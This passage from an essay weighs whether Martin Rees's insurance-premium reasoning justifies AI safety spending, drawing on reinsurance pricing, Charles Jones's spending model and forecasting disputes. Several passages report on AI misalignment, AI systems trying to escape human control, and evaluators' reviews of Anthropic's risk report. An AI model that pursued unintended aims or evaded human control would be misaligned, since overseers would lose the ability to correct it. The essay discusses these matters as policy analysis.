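Real insurers do cover some disasters that hit many customers at once, but they charge more than the expected loss. Bradley gives a pricing formula that is common among reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers:

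price = expected loss + risk load × standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the possible losses vary. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 billion loss. The expected loss is $1 million, but the standard deviation is about $32 million. If the insurer adds a risk load of one tenth of the standard deviation (an invented figure), the price is about $4.2 million, more than four times the fair premium. The load is higher when the new loss is likely to coincide with others the company already covers. Insurers also tend to charge extra when they are unsure of the probability.

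A reinsurer would therefore charge more to cover a catastrophe than Rees's method of multiplying probability by consequences suggests. That doesn't mean governments should spend four times as much on prevention, because much of the extra charge pays for the capital an insurer must hold to cover a huge claim. An asteroid survey doesn't need that capital because it doesn't pay claims.

Reinsurers can also spread their risks across different regions and types of disaster, so that a bad hurricane year in Florida needn't mean heavy losses on their other policies. This works less well as losses become more widespread. Rau (2026), in *Climate Risk and Insurance*, gives the example of an insurer that expects 100 claims a year of £10,000 each and holds £1.3 million. If a flood brings 400 claims in a month, the insurer owes £4 million and goes bankrupt, even if it would have made the money back over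 the next few years. Rau says that insurers facing such losses can raise prices, restrict cover or leave the market, and that all three are happening with climate risks.

AI exclusions are spreading through general liability policies and policies that cover professional mistakes, and most customers haven't checked whether they are affected, according to Lucas (2026) in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*. Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to help insurers price AI risks, told Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it. She has a commercial interest, but Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, also describes insurers retreating from AI and proposes four government policies to help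 develop a market for AI insurance.

Insurers may be cautious partly because a fault in a widely used model could lead thousands of firms to make claims at once. They also have few past claims to estimate the risk from. Either problem could make an insurer exclude AI even if it thought the expected loss was modest. The exclusions apply to ordinary business losses, so they are weak evidence about the chance of an AI catastrophe. They also don't give a government the market price it would need to set Rees's premium.

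## Whether the argument supports spending on AI safety

### What Rees fears from AI

Rees worries more about people misusing technology or depending on it too much than about machines taking over. He told Tucker (2019), in the *Observer*, that the most worrying prospect over the next 10 or 20 years was the misuse of cyber- and biotechnology. He also said that year that a machine takeover seemed like science fiction, and he was still "very skeptical" of the idea on the podcast *Keen On America*, some time after October 2024. He was more concerned about failures of electricity grids and the internet, which he thought could make society collapse within "two or three days".

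At a dinner in Cambridge in March 2026, Rees called engineered pandemics his "number one fear" and also listed nuclear war and AI (Better Futures Programme, *Existential Risks (and Hopes)*, 2026). According to the organisers' summary, he argued that the more immediate danger may be the breakdown of systems that society depends on, rather than a rogue superintelligence.

"AI safety" can mean research into keeping very capable systems under human control, stopping people from using AI to design a pathogen, or making sure that automated infrastructure fails safely. Rees's stated fears most directly support spending on the last two. His scepticism about takeover doesn't rule out paying for research on control, since he argues that people should protect themselves against things they don't expect to happen. But he doesn't supply the probability needed to calculate how much to spend on it.

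### Jones's estimate

The Stanford economist Charles Jones makes the most direct attempt at a figure in a March 2025 draft, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* Jones first notes that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP to deal with COVID-19, which threatened to kill about 0.3 percent of people, and that many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000).

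Jones assumes that spending reduces the risk of extinction, but by less and less as the easier measures run out:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here x is spending and δ₀ is the chance of extinction with no spending, which Jones sets at 1 percent over ten years. The parameter φ is the fraction of that risk that spending could ever remove, which he sets at one half. The parameter α measures how effective the spending is, and he chooses it so that spending one full year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk.

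People should then keep spending until the last dollar does as much good by reducing the risk as it would if they consumed it. That gives:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

The share of income spent on safety is s, and v is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption, or about 180. The effectiveness term, η, is the percentage fall in risk when spending rises by 1 percent. With a cautious η of 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent. Solving the full model gives much larger shares:

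| Assumptions | Share of GDP to spend each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Future people count as much as one extra generation | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with varied inputs, giving no weight to future generations. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in about two thirds of the runs. It was zero in a third of them, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. If the risk is 0.1 percent and the other baseline figures are unchanged, optimal spending is also zero.

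These shares look much too high on Jones's own inputs. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. In the model, that spending cuts the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, a reduction worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. The likely cause is that the model counts ten years of spending when calculating the reduction in risk, but seems to count only one year of lost consumption as the cost. With all ten years of cost included, the baseline justifies no spending, because even the first dollar buys only about 40 cents of benefit.

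Spending on AI safety may still be worthwhile. Nobody has measured how much it reduces the risk, and Jones picked his effectiveness figure as a starting point and then varied it widely. His figures are more useful for finding the break-even point. Spending 1 percent of GDP for ten years costs $8,500 per person, which is worth paying if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least 0.085 percentage points, about a twelfth of the risk he assumes.

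One percent of American GDP is roughly $290 billion a year, and actual spending on AI safety is far below that. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), a pseudonymous forum post, puts the shortfall at more than a factor of a thousand, which implies spending of less than $290 million a year. The post is a weak source, written with the help of AI, and any total depends on how much of the AI companies' own work counts as safety. But even if the true figure is ten times higher, it is only 1 percent of what Jones considers justified in most cases.

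Spending $290 million a year for a decade is justified, counting only American lives, if it lowers the chance of extinction by about one in a million. This is close to the threshold Rees set in his Harvard lecture. Ten times as much spending would need a reduction of about one in 100,000. Expanding a small budget is therefore much easier to justify than spending several percent of GDP, though both arguments assume that the work helps at all.

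### A danger with no record

An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from records of past fires. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that nobody can do anything similar for extinction caused by AI. People have proposed past accidents, animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as comparisons, but these provide little evidence about whether humans will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

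Astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to large ones, but no theory allows this for AI. Estimates of AI risk therefore rest on judgement, and they vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median among forecasters with strong records on other questions was 0.38 percent. A premium based on the first figure would be about eight times as large as one based on the second. Even among the AI experts, the middle half of estimates ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent.

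Forecasters' track records can't show who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never gives a probability below 1 percent. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. So a forecaster could overestimate rare dangers by a factor of thousands and still have an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to study it.

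A reader commented on the essay that the baseline risk is less clear for AI than for asteroids. The baseline for asteroids is the chance of an impact if nobody acts, but AI companies already work on making their products controllable because customers want that. It is therefore hard to say what the risk would be without safety work, and so how much of it extra money would remove. This also affects the break-even figures above, because judging whether a programme achieves a one-in-a-million reduction is no easier than judging the total risk.

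Huw Price, who co-founded CSER with Rees, had already argued that uncertainty of this kind is no reason to set the danger aside. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) responded to an editorial in which *Nature* told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He argued that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Rees commented on the paper before it came out.

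Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. For AI, Price suggests a standard at least as strict as that of commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident per 10 million flights. Under that standard, anyone dismissing the danger would have to be extremely sure of being right.

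This is a good argument for investigating a danger, but not for any particular level of spending. Price borrows a comparison from the philosopher Heather Douglas that helps to reconcile his view with Narayanan and Kapoor's. An emergency room tests many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because the tests cost little and a missed heart attack can kill. A criminal court needs much stronger evidence, because convicting an innocent person is a serious harm. Paying for safety research is more like ordering the heart test, so it requires less evidence than banning a technology, which is more like a conviction.

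Narayanan and Kapoor mainly worry that governments will restrict AI based on made-up numbers. They accept policies that do some good even if the risk turns out to be negligible. Better security and more reliable systems easily meet that standard. Research on controlling a superintelligence may not, so the case for funding it depends more on Price's argument.

### How evaluators judge the risk now

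AI companies and outside evaluators now assess the danger regularly, but mostly in words, and a finance ministry would need numerical probabilities to calculate the expected value of the lives saved. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) calls the expected harm from known misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend, "low". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also considers it "very unlikely" that its models have a severe and pervasive form of misalignment that nobody has noticed.

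METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and they weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. The review was fairly brief and relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing.

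METR had far more access to private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), which covers the danger from AI speeding up AI research. It again agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but it thought they might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

If the risk from AI is low because models aren't yet capable enough to be dangerous, it may rise as they improve. A premium based on today's risk could be out of date within months, unlike one for asteroids. Research also takes time, so if funders wait until evaluators find a high risk, the money could come too late.

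The evidence may improve. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, describes a recent wave of misalignment incidents. This suggests that AI now has a record of small failures, though nobody knows how their frequency relates to the frequency of large ones. Cotra says there are no settled methods for measuring whether systems might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the coming months. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, thinks expert guesses may be the best evidence available, but proposes that policymakers also use tools for handling uncertainty that don't rely on asking for probabilities.

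### Whether the risk is low at all

Fire insurance covers unlikely losses, but in his 2003 book Rees gave civilisation no better than even odds of surviving the century. Even odds, spread evenly over the century, amount to a risk of about 0.7 percent a year, or roughly 1 in 140. If a house had an even chance of burning down while the owner's grandchildren lived in it, few owners would need an analogy to persuade them to protect it.

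Rees's 50 percent odds were for the survival of present civilisation, and they covered every danger he could think of, including nuclear war and engineered disease. He later wrote that he had not expected humanity to wipe itself out. So 50 percent is the wrong value for Jones's δ₀, the chance of extinction from AI alone. The odds are also compatible with Rees's remark in 2014 that even pessimists think the dangers he had in mind will probably not happen, because the chance that at least one of many separate dangers happens can be high even if each is unlikely.

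Some experts estimate a risk from AI alone that is hard to call improbable. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. People who accept such figures can argue more simply than Rees does that a substantial danger deserves a substantial effort. His analogy is most useful for persuading people who think the chance is well below 1 percent.

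### What else the money and worry could do

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that fear of hypothetical disasters is itself harmful. People who hear constantly that the world may end could give up on solving problems, or support reckless measures against a threat that isn't real. A government can pay for research without frightening anyone, so his objection applies more to how Rees hopes to get the money than to the spending itself. Rees said at the Cambridge dinner that politicians respond to mass movements, and he wants charismatic public figures to build them. A campaign strong enough to persuade politicians could also spread the fear that worries Pinker.

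A related complaint, in the *Nature* editorial that Price criticised, is that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI does today. Price replies that regulators need to deal with both, and that present decisions may limit what people can do later. He admits that time and money are finite. The conflict is small where the same work serves both purposes, as with making systems more reliable.

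Budgets as large as Jones's also face a problem that the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck raised in 2015, which is that governments can't value protection against catastrophes one at a time. If AI deserved Jones's average of 8.1 percent of GDP and nine other dangers deserved the same, the total would be 81 percent. People would refuse to pay long before the total got that high, because each payment leaves them poorer and makes the next one hurt more. The value of averting one danger also depends directly on the others. Surviving AI is worth less if a pandemic is likely to kill everyone soon afterwards, so protection against one can make protection against the other more worthwhile. These problems matter little at the present scale of AI safety spending, since even ten times the forum post's upper limit is only about 0.01 percent of the American economy.

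Safety measures can also deprive people of a technology's benefits. Rees accepts that caution about particle accelerators has this "hidden cost of saying no", as the physicist Freeman Dyson called it, and the benefits of AI could be much larger. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) considers an AI that brings very rapid economic growth but has a one-off chance of killing everyone. Someone with logarithmic utility would accept a 33 percent chance of death. More risk-averse people would accept 2 percent or less, because extra consumption means little to those who are already comfortable. But if AI also halved the death rate by curing diseases, even very risk-averse people would accept about 25 percent.

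In that calculation, dying of cancer and dying because of AI are equally bad for the person who dies. Rees would object that cancer doesn't end humanity. Anyone who shares his view of extinction should accept much less risk than Jones's figures allow. The figures also concern whether to develop AI at all. Safety research doesn't require people to give up the cures, and it may make them safe to pursue. The lost benefits become important if safety measures delay AI substantially, since people who would have lived could die waiting for cures.

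### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Multiplying a large enough loss by its probability can justify almost any expense. With Newberry's figure of 10²⁷ future lives, a project that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a billion billion would save a billion lives in expectation. Nobody could check whether a project had so small an effect, so funding would go to the projects whose supporters described the largest possible future.

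Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything else. They say this reasoning strongly influences people who work on AI safety. It would also always make preventing extinction everyone's top priority, whatever the evidence.

Rees comes close to this argument when he says that people should not accept even a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction. With 8 billion people alive, a risk that small amounts to eight expected deaths, so removing it would be worth only $80 million at $10 million a life. Refusing the risk at any price makes sense only if the people who might live later count for a great deal.

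His case for paying a premium doesn't depend on such tiny probabilities or so many future people. Even a 0.38 percent risk, the lower of the two medians in the forecasting tournament, means about 30 million expected deaths among people alive today. If that estimate is a hundred times too high, there would still be about 300,000 expected deaths, and preventing them would be worth $3 trillion at $10 million a life.
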